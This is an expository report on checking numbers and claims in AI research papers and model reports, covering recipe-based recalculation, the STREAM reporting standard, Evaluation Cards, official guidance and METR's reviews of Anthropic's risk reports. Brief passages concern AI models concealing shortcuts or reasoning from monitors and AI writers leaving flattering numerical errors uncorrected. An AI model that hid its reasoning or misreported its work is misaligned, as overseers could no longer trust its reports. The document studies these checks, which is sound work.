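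*ProReviewer* (2026) describes an AI reviewer that found 27% of the errors planted in 115 papers, more than any system it was compared with. It missed many numerical inconsistencies, and it recorded some other errors in its working notes but left them out of the final review.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, found a similar gap between detecting flawed statistics and discounting them. They showed six models a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source supported its estimate with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error far too small for a sample of 2,400. When Claude Opus 4.5 saw that claim alone and had to review its statistics, it identified the flaw every time. But in the discussion, impossible statistics increased the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did, averaged over the six models and three subjects.

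Warnings helped some models but also made them rely less on valid statistics. Pradhan and Goley gave the models a checklist naming the exact flaws to look for, and measured the influence of the source presenting the statistics from 0 (the model follows the other sources) to 1 (it adopts this source's estimate). For Opus 4.5, the influence of impossible statistics fell from 0.67 to 0.28, and that of valid ones from 0.68 to 0.50. Pradhan and Goley describe the result as blanket scepticism. That seems slightly too harsh for Opus, since the drop was about twice as large for impossible statistics, but some of the other models did not distinguish between the two.

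### Tracing a number to its source

A reviewer with access to the raw results can look for the reported number there, but finding it doesn't prove that it was reported correctly. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) labelled 256 numbers from papers written by AI research agents and compared each with the agent's own files. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the files, but they belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. One kind of error they looked for was a standard deviation reported as a mean.

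A simple search for the value accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers. In one paper, the reported result of 0.1000 appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker. It finds every place where a reported value occurs and scores each place by how many words it shares with the sentence or table cell that reports the value. It then repeats the search with up to ten slightly different values, and certifies the reported value only if its score is high enough and higher than all of theirs. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications they checked.

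Because of this caution, the checker certified only about 23% of the numbers. Annotators could trace most of the others, 57% in one sample and 72% in another, so the lack of a certificate is weak evidence of an error. A language model given the same evidence correctly accepted more of the traceable numbers, but it also accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

PaperAnchor avoids the search for sources by having the writing agent supply a recipe for every number in a paper. The recipe is a few lines of code that calculate the value from the raw data. The checker runs it and compares the result with the printed number. The recipe must not contain the printed number or rely on written notes, which may be out of date.

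Nguyen and Bagci first used this check on errors that agents had made on their own. Agents revising drafts about ten research projects added or changed 1,192 numbers. Two AI models independently audited a random sample of 300 and agreed that 13 were wrong, or about 4%. The rate rises to about 6% if we exclude the 85 numbers that at least one model considered a setting or another non-claim. Typical errors included a rounding slip and a difference of 48 test runs out of 200 reported as "48 points" instead of 24.

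People then recalculated 122 of the 300 numbers by hand and found 16 errors, including two that both AI models had missed. The table shows how many of the 16 each check caught.

| Check | Errors caught (of 16) |
|---|---|
| Search for a matching stored value | 3 |
| Rerun the writer's recipe | 14 |
| Audit by Opus 5.5 | 12 |
| Recipe and Opus audit together | 16 |

The Opus audit in the table reported any number with even a small estimated chance of error, a cutoff that Nguyen and Bagci set after seeing the results. The 14 out of 16 may also be slightly too high, because the people checked every number that the recipe check had flagged but only a random 76 of those that it and both models had passed. They found no errors in the 76, so the rest probably contained few.

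Human checkers also make mistakes. Two people recalculated the same 50 numbers and agreed on 47. One checker accepted written notes as evidence and so passed the other three, which the second checker and both models rejected.

### Automatic and optional checks

Nguyen and Bagci next tested when the check should run. They planted 138 errors across 24 drafts: 96 improved a result of the paper's own method by 6% to 13%, and 42 were small errors in a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review, under one of seven arrangements.

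| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Errors corrected (of 138) |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 61 |
| Optional tool, described in the instructions | 2.96 | 67 |
| Random refusals of edits, with no check | 2.71 | 73 |
| Opus audit of the finished paper, then a second revision | 0.12 | 135 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 137 (1 deleted) |
| Automatic block on edits that fail | 0 | 138 |
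| Software fills in each number from its recipe | 0 | 138 |

The optional tool used the same code and rules as the automatic checks but did no better than having no check, within the uncertainty of the experiment. The random refusals, included to test whether interruption alone would make the writer more careful, made little difference. Blocking bad edits worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many steps.

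The automatic checks removed the flattering errors as completely as the neutral ones. Nguyen and Bagci then added a note from the "lead author" telling the agent not to weaken the headline results. With automatic messages, the agent still corrected all 96 flattering errors. With the optional tool, it corrected 53 when the note was present and 54 when it was absent.

This is encouraging, but one sentence of pressure is weaker than a company's interest in a product launch. The optional tool's failure may also be specific to Sonnet. When offered the same tool, the smaller Haiku 5.5 left about one in seven errors in place, and Opus 5.5 left none. Nguyen and Bagci didn't test those two models without any check, so the tool may not explain their results.

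Another drawback is that the writers published fewer new results. Without a check, they added about 31 numbers per paper when the review asked for more analysis, compared with 13 when they received automatic messages.

Zubeldia and colleagues found a related difference in how well two systems caught citation errors in astrophysics papers. Their own system, Skepthical, had to read the cited papers and found 46.7% of the errors. Claude Code could have downloaded the cited papers but never did, according to its records, and found 26.7%. Skepthical also used models from three companies, so the required reading may not explain the whole gap. Skepthical had no such advantage on the machine learning papers, perhaps because the models' training data already covered that literature.

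### The neighbouring quantity

PaperAnchor's recipe check missed two of the 16 human-found errors because the recipe correctly calculated a slightly different quantity from the one in the sentence. In one case, the paper reported 14 data series and the recipe counted 14 entries, but two of those entries were variants of series already on the list.

The check misses metric substitutions for the same reason. It confirms that a value comes from the data, but not that the value is the metric the author names. The invented message filter has a precision of 47% and an F1 score of 59%. If an author reports its precision as 59% and attaches a recipe that calculates F1, the recipe returns 59% and the number passes.

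Nguyen and Bagci changed only the printed numbers and left the correct recipes in place, so the planted errors couldn't reveal this weakness. The automatic checks caught every planted number that didn't match its calculation, but the experiment didn't test them on calculations that didn't match their sentences.

PaperAnchor has the writer describe in one line what each recipe calculates, and a person or a second model can compare that line with the sentence. The substitution is obvious if the line reads "F1 score of the filter", but if it reads "precision", someone has to read the code to catch it.

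However, reading the writer's calculation first can mislead an auditor. In an earlier audit, models that could see the calculations reported 40 errors. A second audit without the calculations reached different conclusions about 17 of them. In about ten of those, the first auditor had followed a calculation for a related quantity and compared the printed number with the wrong value.

The same two researchers tested a check on meaning in their paper-writing system, *Scientist Crew* (2026). An AI agent called the claim auditor does this check by comparing the paper's sentences with its evidence. The researchers rewrote six claims to say more than the evidence supported, for instance by describing a comparison that nobody had run. The auditor flagged all six in each of three trials and raised two false alarms in total on 19 unchanged claims.

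The auditor did less well on overstatements that the writing agents had produced. Two people read five finished papers and found five sentences that claimed more than the study had tested, such as a statement about "linear classifiers" when the study had tried only one kind. The auditor caught three of the five. It accepted sentences like the one about "linear classifiers" because it could link them to narrower claims that the data supported.

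The researchers then required the auditor to list what each study had not tested, and it caught four of the five sentences. They wrote this rule after seeing those sentences, so the improvement may not carry over to new papers. Both versions also missed the only wrong number among the 618 that the people checked, a p-value that they could not reproduce from the data. The auditor checks claims without recalculating numbers, so finding both kinds of error requires a separate recalculation.

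### What the printed numbers can reveal

Some checks need only the published numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe two from psychology. Statcheck recalculates p-values from the test statistics printed beside them. A p-value measures how surprising a result would be if there were no real effect. When Statcheck was run on about 250,000 p-values, it found at least one inconsistency in roughly half of the papers they came from. The GRIM test checks whether a reported average is possible given the number of observations.

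Suppose a safety test has 33 questions, each marked right or wrong. A single run can produce only 34 different scores, spaced about 3 points apart. It can score 84.8% (28 correct) or 87.9% (29 correct), but a reported accuracy of 86.4% is impossible because it would require 28.5 correct answers.

The number could still be correct but mislabeled. A model that correctly answers "yes" 19 times and makes six mistakes has an accuracy of 81.8% but an F1 score of 86.4%. The 86.4% could also be the average accuracy of two runs, with 57 correct answers out of 66. The GRIM test shows that the number and its description are inconsistent, but not which is wrong.

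The test can't detect a majority vote or a pass@k score presented as a single attempt, since each question still counts as right or wrong. xAI's disputed 93.3% on the 2025 AIME passes because it equals 28 correct answers out of 30. Grok 3 mini's 90.8% fails because 27 correct answers give 90.0% and 28 give 93.3%. That score may well be a legitimate average over several votes, such as 109 correct answers out of 120.

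The GRIM test also catches fewer errors on longer tests and with heavier rounding. On 33 questions, a third of whole percentages are possible scores. With 1,000 or more questions, every percentage with one decimal place is possible, so GRIM catches nothing.

Recalculating p-values can catch errors even when a paper doesn't print a test statistic. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* reports p-values below 0.0000001 for the benefit of logs and code on all four faults it studied. For one of them, the selective reporting of the best test results, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 70.0% on 200 cases, which gives a p-value of about 0.001. The improvement is still statistically significant, so the paper's conclusion holds.

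### False alarms

A check that sometimes raises false alarms may be good enough for drafts but not for public criticism. A writer can often clear up a false alarm with one edit, but an outside critic who publishes a false alarm has wrongly accused someone.

PaperAnchor's recipe check flagged 24 (12%) of the 193 numbers that both AI audits marked correct. Real errors were rare, so these false alarms outnumbered the 12 errors it caught that both audits agreed on by two to one. Some of the false alarms came from recipes that broke a rule or were missing, which a writing agent could fix during a normal session. The improved claim auditor also flagged 12% of the sentences that people had accepted.

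The AI auditor in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* would be correct less often when it flagged ordinary papers, because half of its test cases contained misuse. If only 2% of papers contained misuse, about 5% of its flags would be correct, even with access to logs and code.

Zubeldia and colleagues report much lower "false-positive rates", but they use the term for a different measure. Their 2.8% for Skepthical on the astrophysics papers is the share of its 106 flags that judges considered clearly false, so comparing it with the 29% from the other study would be a metric substitution.

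For the stronger systems in the study, judges considered 3% of flags on general issues false, but 30% of mathematics flags on astrophysics papers and 67% of those on machine learning papers. A reviewer should therefore recheck a reported mathematical error before passing it on.

### A short checking procedure

These experiments suggest an order of work for someone checking a claim about an AI system's score.

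1. Write down what the sentence says was measured, including what the percentage is a share of, how many attempts the system had and how the tester combined them. Do this before reading the author's calculation, because auditors who saw the recipes sometimes adopted their mistakes.
2. Find the exact table cell or test run behind the number, and compare its label with the description from step 1. Finding the same value somewhere in the results isn't enough.
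3. Check whether the number is possible given the number of questions, and whether it agrees with the other reported scores. If the report gives F1 and recall, calculate precision from them.
4. For a comparison, write the same description for the other side. Then list any missing scores or test conditions, since omissions were the only errors that every system in Litvak's test missed.
5. If the raw results are available, recalculate the number from them. Ask a second person, or a model from another company, whether the calculation matches the sentence, and give them that one claim instead of the whole report.
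6. Report each mismatch separately from any overall score or recommendation, and settle it before publication. Treat a number that can't be traced as unverified, not as false.

Authors can automate the recalculation to run after every edit. A person or a second model should compare the descriptions again whenever someone shortens the text. Outsiders need only the published report for steps 1 to 4, although the table they find in step 2 may not be clearly labeled. They can do step 5 only if the developer has released its records.

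## Reporting standards and audits of model reports

Many of the checks in the previous section need details that developers are free to leave out, such as how many attempts a model had. Reporting standards list what a report should include. One such standard, STREAM, covers benchmark tests of chemical and biological capabilities. McCaslin and colleagues published it in August 2025, after taking comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

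STREAM has 28 criteria. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum version and a full point for meeting the stricter one. The information must appear in the model report itself, so a developer gets no credit for details that appear only in the benchmark's original paper.

### What each STREAM item would expose

The table lists the criteria that matter most for metric substitution.

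| What the developer should state | Error it would expose |
|---|---|
| Answer format, scoring details that readers wouldn't guess, and departures from the benchmark's recommended method | An easier version of a test quoted under the name of a harder one |
| Number of questions used, and the size of the full test | A score on a subset quoted as a score on the whole test |
| Sampling strategy, tools, supporting software and resource limits | A best-of-n or tool-assisted score compared with a single unaided attempt |
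| The most relevant summary score, such as the mean or maximum, and why | An average quoted where the best run matters, or the reverse |
| Margin of error and number of runs | One lucky run quoted as typical |
| Human scores, and differences between the human and AI tests | A model compared with experts who took a harder test |
| Results that would have changed the conclusion, and whether the developer registered them in advance | A conclusion that stays the same whatever the score |

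A model report may need to define its metric as well as name it. McCaslin and colleagues note that "accuracy" sometimes needs a precise condition, such as whether answers had to match the key exactly. In one of their invented examples, a model writes laboratory protocols and earns a point for each correct step. A model that got five of six steps right in every protocol would score 83% without writing any fully correct protocols.

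The rule on departures from the recommended method applies only if the developer has departed from that method, and outsiders often can't tell. McCaslin and colleagues concede that breaking such conditional rules may not affect a report's grade. The requirement to state the answer format is more dependable because it always applies. OpenAI had named the format it used for the virology test, so Reed and colleagues could offer an explanation for the tie between o3 and o1.

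Developers can report either the mean or the maximum, as long as they explain the choice. McCaslin and colleagues expect both to be informative in most cases. The mean shows typical behaviour, but a single dangerous answer could do serious harm, so the maximum may deserve more weight. A developer could still get full credit for reporting only the mean.

The choice between reporting a mean and a maximum score can change the conclusion about a model's safety. In one of STREAM's invented examples, a model has a mean score of 47.3% and a maximum of 68.8%. In another, a score below 60% on a laboratory test is strong evidence that a model lacks the dangerous skill. If both examples described the same test, the model's mean score would fall below the threshold, but its maximum would not. A threshold therefore needs a rule for aggregating scores, which STREAM doesn't explicitly call for.

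A maximum also means little without the number of runs. The invented model's scores have a standard deviation of 8.2 points. If they follow a normal distribution, its best run would average about 57% out of five runs, 60% out of ten and 66% out of fifty. STREAM asks for the number of runs, but only for full credit. (Its own examples describe the 47.3% as the mean of ten runs in one place and of five in another.)

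The elicitation criterion would expose a comparison like xAI's Grok 3 chart, because even its minimum requirement includes disclosing the sampling strategy. But disclosing several conditions doesn't separate their effects. In one of STREAM's example tables, a score rises from 52.6% to 63.7% when the model gets higher resource limits and the tester switches from the mean of five runs to the best of five. Readers can't tell how much of the 11-point rise came from the switch to best of five.

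McCaslin and colleagues want testers to use the same metrics for people and models wherever possible. In their hypothetical example, experts average 62% on the whole test, but the microbiologists among them average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens, their specialty. A model that scored 65% on the whole test would beat the experts' 62%, so a developer hoping to show low risk would prefer to compare it with the microbiologists' 71.2%, even though that figure comes from different questions.

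The last item in the table is about the conclusion. Google kept the same verdict on Gemini 2.5 Pro when the model's AI research score rose nearly fivefold. If Google had registered a threshold before the test and published it, readers could have told whether the higher score should have changed the verdict. Developers can revise an interpretation after registering it, but they should disclose the change.

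STREAM rates only the reporting, so a badly designed test can earn full marks if the report describes it fully. It also does not fully cover attempts to break a model's safeguards, and *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) points out that STREAM excludes randomised trials, which can measure how much an AI system helps people with a task.

### The audit of three 2025 reports

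In October 2025, Reed and colleagues graded three model reports from that spring against STREAM: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. They chose companies that were already among the most open about the kind of tests STREAM covers. All three auditors had helped write STREAM. The companies had published their reports before it existed, so the grades show what they disclosed without being asked.

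For most tests, two auditors independently graded each criterion and wrote down their reasons. Only one auditor did this for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because time was short. All three auditors then discussed every grade, settled a few disagreements by majority vote, and invited the companies to comment.

Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so at most 23 apply to any one test. The table gives the results from the audit's main text, counting criteria that a report met at least partially.

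| Report and test | Criteria met | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o3, ProtocolQA (laboratory protocols) | 11 of 20 | 55% |
| o3, long-form biological risk questions | 8 of 22 | 36% |
| Claude Opus 4, best-reported test (LAB-Bench) | 11 of 23 | 48% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best-reported tests | 5 of 19 | 26% |

Two of the denominators may have been swapped. STREAM applies 23 criteria to an open-ended test with a human comparison and 20 to a multiple-choice test with a human comparison. OpenAI had made ProtocolQA open-ended, while LAB-Bench is normally multiple choice. If the denominators were swapped, the correct shares are 48% for o3 and 55% for Claude Opus 4, reversing their order.

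Reed and colleagues also took the best grade that any of the 12 tests received on each criterion. By that measure, developers met 16 of the 23 criteria at least partially, including eight fully, but no single test in the table met more than 11 at least partially. The audit uses the combined result to show what developers could achieve by copying each other's best practices, but it would be misleading as a grade for the industry.

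The virology test shows how such copying could help. Google gave confidence intervals but no human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores but no confidence intervals. A reader of any one report couldn't properly judge whether chance could explain the gap between the model and the experts.

No report met the other seven criteria. The audit's main text lists three of them: an example question, full details of elicitation, and the results that would have changed the conclusion. The last two are directly relevant to metric substitution. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers may keep elicitation details private for security or commercial reasons. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark but did not explain how the results would combine into a higher risk rating.

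Three reports from one spring can't represent the industry, and Reed and colleagues had the impression that reporting was becoming more detailed. The Future of Life Institute's comparison, *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (November 2025), covers other kinds of risk. For example, its entry on Anthropic's hacking tests lists 23 private challenges and the tools available to the model. The comparison marks missing information as "Not Mentioned" but doesn't grade the reports against STREAM.

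### Evaluation Cards

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that gathers published results automatically instead of asking developers to fill in another form. The system links each score to a benchmark, a part of that benchmark and a metric. For example, it traces the claim that GPT-5 scores 99.4% on the mathematics benchmark MATH to the model's accuracy on the advanced questions in a 500-question version. A reader can see that the score does not cover the whole benchmark.

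In June 2026 the system held 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5% of model, benchmark and metric combinations, it lacked at least one setting needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum answer length. Among 180 model-benchmark pairs that both the developer and an outsider reported, developers supplied none of the basic settings, and outsiders supplied 16.6% of them on average.

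These figures describe the database, so a setting that a company published in a PDF but nobody copied into it would presumably count as missing. The settings also don't include the number of attempts, so a best-of-64 score presented as a single attempt could still pass this check.

The system also grades how well each benchmark is documented, and the median score is 10.7%, or three of 28 fields. But Reuel and colleagues had matching records of the benchmarks' design and purpose for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. Among the benchmarks used to test GPT-5, those with a matching record scored 93% and the others 11%. The median therefore largely reflects missing records, and quoting it as the share of necessary information that benchmark designers publish would be a mistake.

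Only 1.8% of the model-benchmark pairs have results from more than one party. Reuel and colleagues found scores that differed by more than 5% in 7.2% of those pairs, and in 51.9% of 181 groups of results that share a metric and come from several organisations. Either figure can mislead if quoted without its denominator. The 5% cut-off also does not account for chance, and on a 30-question test a difference of two questions would exceed it.

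Organisations sometimes report very different scores for the same model name on the same test. Hugging Face reported 20.9% for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro, which tests general knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact reported 61.8%. Llama 3.2 comes in several sizes, so the two scores may be for different models.

Reuel and colleagues warn of "safetywashing", in which developers present a high completeness score as proof of a good test. The score measures only how much of the documentation exists, so treating it as a measure of quality would be another metric substitution. The system therefore gives no letter grades or pass marks, but Reuel and colleagues accept that they can't fully prevent the misreading.

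### Official guidance and rules on attempts

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, a guide for outside testers. The network warns that pass@k, majority vote and the average over several tries measure different things, and asks testers to document both the metric and the aggregation method. It suggests using average accuracy to measure typical performance and worst-case figures to measure risk.

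Under the guidance, graders and scoring criteria should always be the same for every model, but prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find out what each model can do at its best. This suggests that a chart could compare models using different prompts but not different aggregation rules, although the guidance doesn't state this explicitly.

The guidance also tells testers to keep the questions they use for adjusting prompts and settings separate from those they use for the final score. This keeps them from reporting the best score from many trial settings as an ordinary test result. The guidance suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score as a starting point. On the 30-problem AIME, that would leave six to nine problems, each worth 11 to 17 percentage points, so splitting the questions this way can make a small test too noisy to be useful.

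The document does not cover tests of safeguards, most tests of AI agents, or the interpretation of results, so it offers little direct help with attack success rates or with deciding what a low hacking score proves.

In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's innovation ministry (ISED) asks testers to publish the equation or code behind each metric. Testers should also state whether a score is for a single try or for hundreds of rewordings of the same question, as someone attempting a jailbreak might use.

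The ministry also wants confidence intervals in almost every report. A model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an accuracy of exactly 83% on those questions, but its accuracy on similar questions could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%. NIST AI 800-3, a statistical report from the US standards agency, draws the same distinction between accuracy on a benchmark and accuracy in general. If a report gives only "accuracy", readers have to guess which one is meant.

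NIST's practical guidance is less settled. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency invited comments until March 31, 2026, on NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary guidance. The international guidance still cited that draft in July. One response, Princeton's *NIST benchmark reliability*, urged NIST to make reliability a goal alongside accuracy. Models with the same average accuracy may not be equally consistent from one try to the next. A second NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), sets out a general four-stage method for designing tests.

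Requiring disclosure still leaves each developer free to choose its own aggregation rule. Benchmark owners could accept only scores from one attempt per task, which would make all entries comparable in that respect but exclude useful results from repeated attempts. They could keep those results by listing single-attempt and multiple-attempt scores in separate columns, provided that no one fills a gap in one column with a number from the other.

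### Whether standards reduce errors or reveal them

Medicine has had reporting checklists and public trial registries for much longer than AI research has. All five journals that Goldacre and colleagues studied had endorsed the standard that forbids undeclared changes of outcome, yet most of the trials in the study broke it. Endorsing a standard doesn't ensure compliance. Undeclared changes might have been even more common without the standard, but the study can't show this because it included only journals that had endorsed it.

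Registration made the errors visible, but public correction was less common because the journals published fewer than half of the letters that pointed out the problems. Advance registration is rare in AI, and none of the benchmarks in the Evaluation Cards database has a registration link.

Machine learning has a precedent in the reproducibility checklist that the NeurIPS conference introduced in 2019, which McCaslin and colleagues call perhaps the most successful of its kind. But Bianchi and colleagues found that their AI checker flagged more mistakes per NeurIPS paper in 2025 than in 2021. This doesn't mean the checklist failed, because it covers how authors describe their methods, data and code, which wouldn't necessarily catch a wrong formula, and nobody knows how many mistakes the same papers would have contained without it.

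In Nguyen and Bagci's experiment with planted errors, an AI writer did little better with an optional checking tool than with none, but it dealt with every error when the same check ran automatically. This suggests that a standard will prevent more errors if someone has to apply it before publication than if authors can choose whether to consult it, though people and companies may respond differently.

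The 2025 audit can't show whether STREAM has improved reporting, because the three reports came out before STREAM did. A fair test would grade later reports from the same companies and separately count the claims that name or compare measures wrongly. Without that count, reviewers could mistake more completed fields for fewer errors.

### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Companies prepare model reports quickly, and a long checklist adds work. McCaslin and colleagues reply that developers can meet many criteria in a few sentences, and they supply a template. Reed and colleagues add that developers can copy some missing details, such as the number of questions, from the benchmark's own paper.

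This reply is weaker for criteria that require new research. STREAM gives a hypothetical example of a human comparison in which 15 experts each work for up to eight hours at $200 an hour, which would cost up to $24,000 for one test before bonuses. Developers can instead explain why they have no human comparison and offer another reference point.

Developers can report the details needed to expose a substitution without running a new experiment, because they must already know the metric, question set, number of attempts, aggregation rule, tools and model version to run the test. Gringras and Salahshoor have proposed a seven-field list, VERSIO-AI, for studies of ready-made AI models. They argue that the committees behind existing medical checklists could add those fields with little effort.

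The need for secrecy is a more serious objection, because details of how a model was tested on biological weapons could help someone build one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), a brief from an industry body, proposes three levels of disclosure to balance this risk against the benefits of openness. The Canadian guidance likewise sets out separately what testers should tell the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the model's developer. STREAM lets developers withhold hazardous details without losing credit if an independent body sees them and vouches for them in the report.

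Very few of the facts that expose a metric substitution are hazardous to publish. A developer can disclose that a score is the best of ten attempts on 48 questions without revealing anything about how to make a pathogen. Prompts and methods for getting around safeguards are hazardous to publish, so the public has to rely on whoever vouches for them. A statement vouching for them would be more useful if it confirmed the metric and the number of attempts as well as the general quality of the work.

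The third objection is that developers will complete the form without telling readers much. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that 498 of the 500 most-downloaded open models on Hugging Face had a model card and 376 had safety-specific fields. But the safety sections often gave general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", without describing any test.

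McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. They ask what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answers, rather than whether a report describes how a test was developed. However, the Canadian guidance warns that overly rigid approaches could encourage gaming.

Developers can game a reporting standard more easily if it grades reports by total score. If 20 criteria apply to a test and the developer leaves out only the sampling strategy, the report fails the elicitation criterion but can still score 95% by meeting the other 19. Readers wouldn't know whether the result came from one attempt or 64. McCaslin and colleagues require full marks on every applicable criterion before they accept a report as sufficient for independent scrutiny.

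## Independent evaluators and regulators

An outsider can check the arithmetic of a published score or, as Epoch AI did with o3, rerun the test on the released model. Neither method reveals what a developer measured but did not publish. Since 2025, a few evaluators have also read private drafts, questioned staff and examined internal data. METR has published several reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

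### The 2025 pilot

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) examined Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against their developer's intentions. METR read the unredacted report, an internal critique of it and sample test data, and asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions. It also got permission to interview employees who hadn't seen the company's answers, but interviewed only one before publication.

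METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but found some of the claims imprecise. Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on "complex" tasks, but hadn't specified how complex, so METR suggested stating a task length instead. Anthropic had also written that Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that took more than tens of minutes, but its published results did not include very expensive setups, such as a vote over 1,000 samples. METR thought such a setup might let the model do many hour-long software tasks reliably, though it doubted that this would make the model dangerous.

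METR also questioned whether two pieces of evidence measured what Anthropic used them to show. Anthropic cited Opus 4's vulnerability to jailbreaks and prompt injection as a sign that it couldn't carry out complex plans, but METR considered the two largely unrelated. Anthropic also argued that the model wasn't learning to hide its shortcuts, because mentions of shortcuts in its written reasoning had fallen at the same rate as shortcuts in its code. Both counts included only the cases Anthropic had caught, and METR saw no clear reason why equal declines would rule out concealment.

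Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on what the model wrote in its reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report. METR couldn't directly verify some other figures, including Anthropic's estimates of how much more computing power had gone into newer models.

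The published review lists 12 issues, three of them significant. An earlier draft listed 23, six of them significant, and Anthropic fixed many of the issues before publication. The fixes help readers of the risk report, but they also mean the published list understates how many problems the review found.

### A survey with a missing answer

METR found a clearer substitution in Anthropic's February 2026 report. The company wanted to show that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate AI research. Most of its tests had become too easy to show this, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and supporting software. Anthropic reported that none of the employees believed the model met this threshold.

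METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* explains how Anthropic arrived at "none".

| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| First answers | 11 chose "unlikely", 5 gave other answers |
| After Anthropic followed up with the five | 15 answered "unlikely", 1 never directly answered |
| Published summary | None of the 16 believed the model met the threshold |

The lowest option on the form was "Unlikely", which meant a chance below 50%, so an employee who saw a 45% chance would have had to choose it. Even with the missing answer counted correctly, the survey showed only that 15 people put the chance below 50%, which is weak support for calling the risk "very low". METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%.

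Anthropic followed up only with the employees whose answers implied a higher risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure on these employees, but it had only summaries of the conversations. The risk report also dropped the word "modest" from its description of the improvements, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was.

METR (2026) called the report's evidence inadequate but agreed with its conclusion, because METR's tests and months of public use suggested that the model couldn't automate research. Anthropic had already disclosed in the model's system card that five people first answered differently, which makes deliberate concealment less likely. But METR learned about the missing answer only from private correspondence, so an ordinary reader could not have caught the error.

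METR expected Anthropic to correct the count and restore the word "modest". It published one review of the original report and one of the expected revision, and recommended the review of the original to readers. This kept a record of the error after the correction.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which METR was allowed to read. There, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and said this was more likely too high than too low, though the true factor could plausibly exceed two. From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative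 than "less than two".

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its share offering that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed.

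The August understatement seems to have had little to do with the choice of measure. Brinsa describes the public and private versions as giving the same kind of estimate, so Anthropic didn't swap one metric for another. The public version reported whether the estimate was above or below two but left out how close to two it was.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, but its measure differs from the one in the August sentence. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic's factor compared its research with the same research done without AI. METR compared recent progress with progress from March 2024 to October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the increase. If so, AI alone would account for a factor of about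 1.8, not the full doubling. METR's finding is therefore compatible with the August sentence, and Anthropic's own private estimate is better evidence of understatement.

METR's figure also depends on the analysis behind it. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the benchmark trend gave a factor of 1.9 in the main analysis and 1.1 to 2.9 in the alternatives. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that an earlier estimate of about 1.7 rose to 1.9 after METR added more unreleased models. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees said they felt about 12 times faster at their own work, but quoting that as the company's rate of progress would be a serious metric substitution.

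METR limited its finding to well-specified tasks, meaning tasks with clear goals and easily graded results. In the summary line of its story, AP (2026) omitted this limit and said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier.

### Terms of access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic had the right to redact the February review or veto its publication. It still had both rights over *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a METR review that relied on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic used neither right on this later review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

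In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced employee-like access for a METR team. A month later, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four outside organisations.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR employees | Teams from Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Employee-like access, including internal tools | A scope agreed separately with each organisation |
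| Who publishes | METR, with no company veto | Each organisation independently |
| What the company can do to the text | Require narrow redactions | Redact confidential information and request delays |

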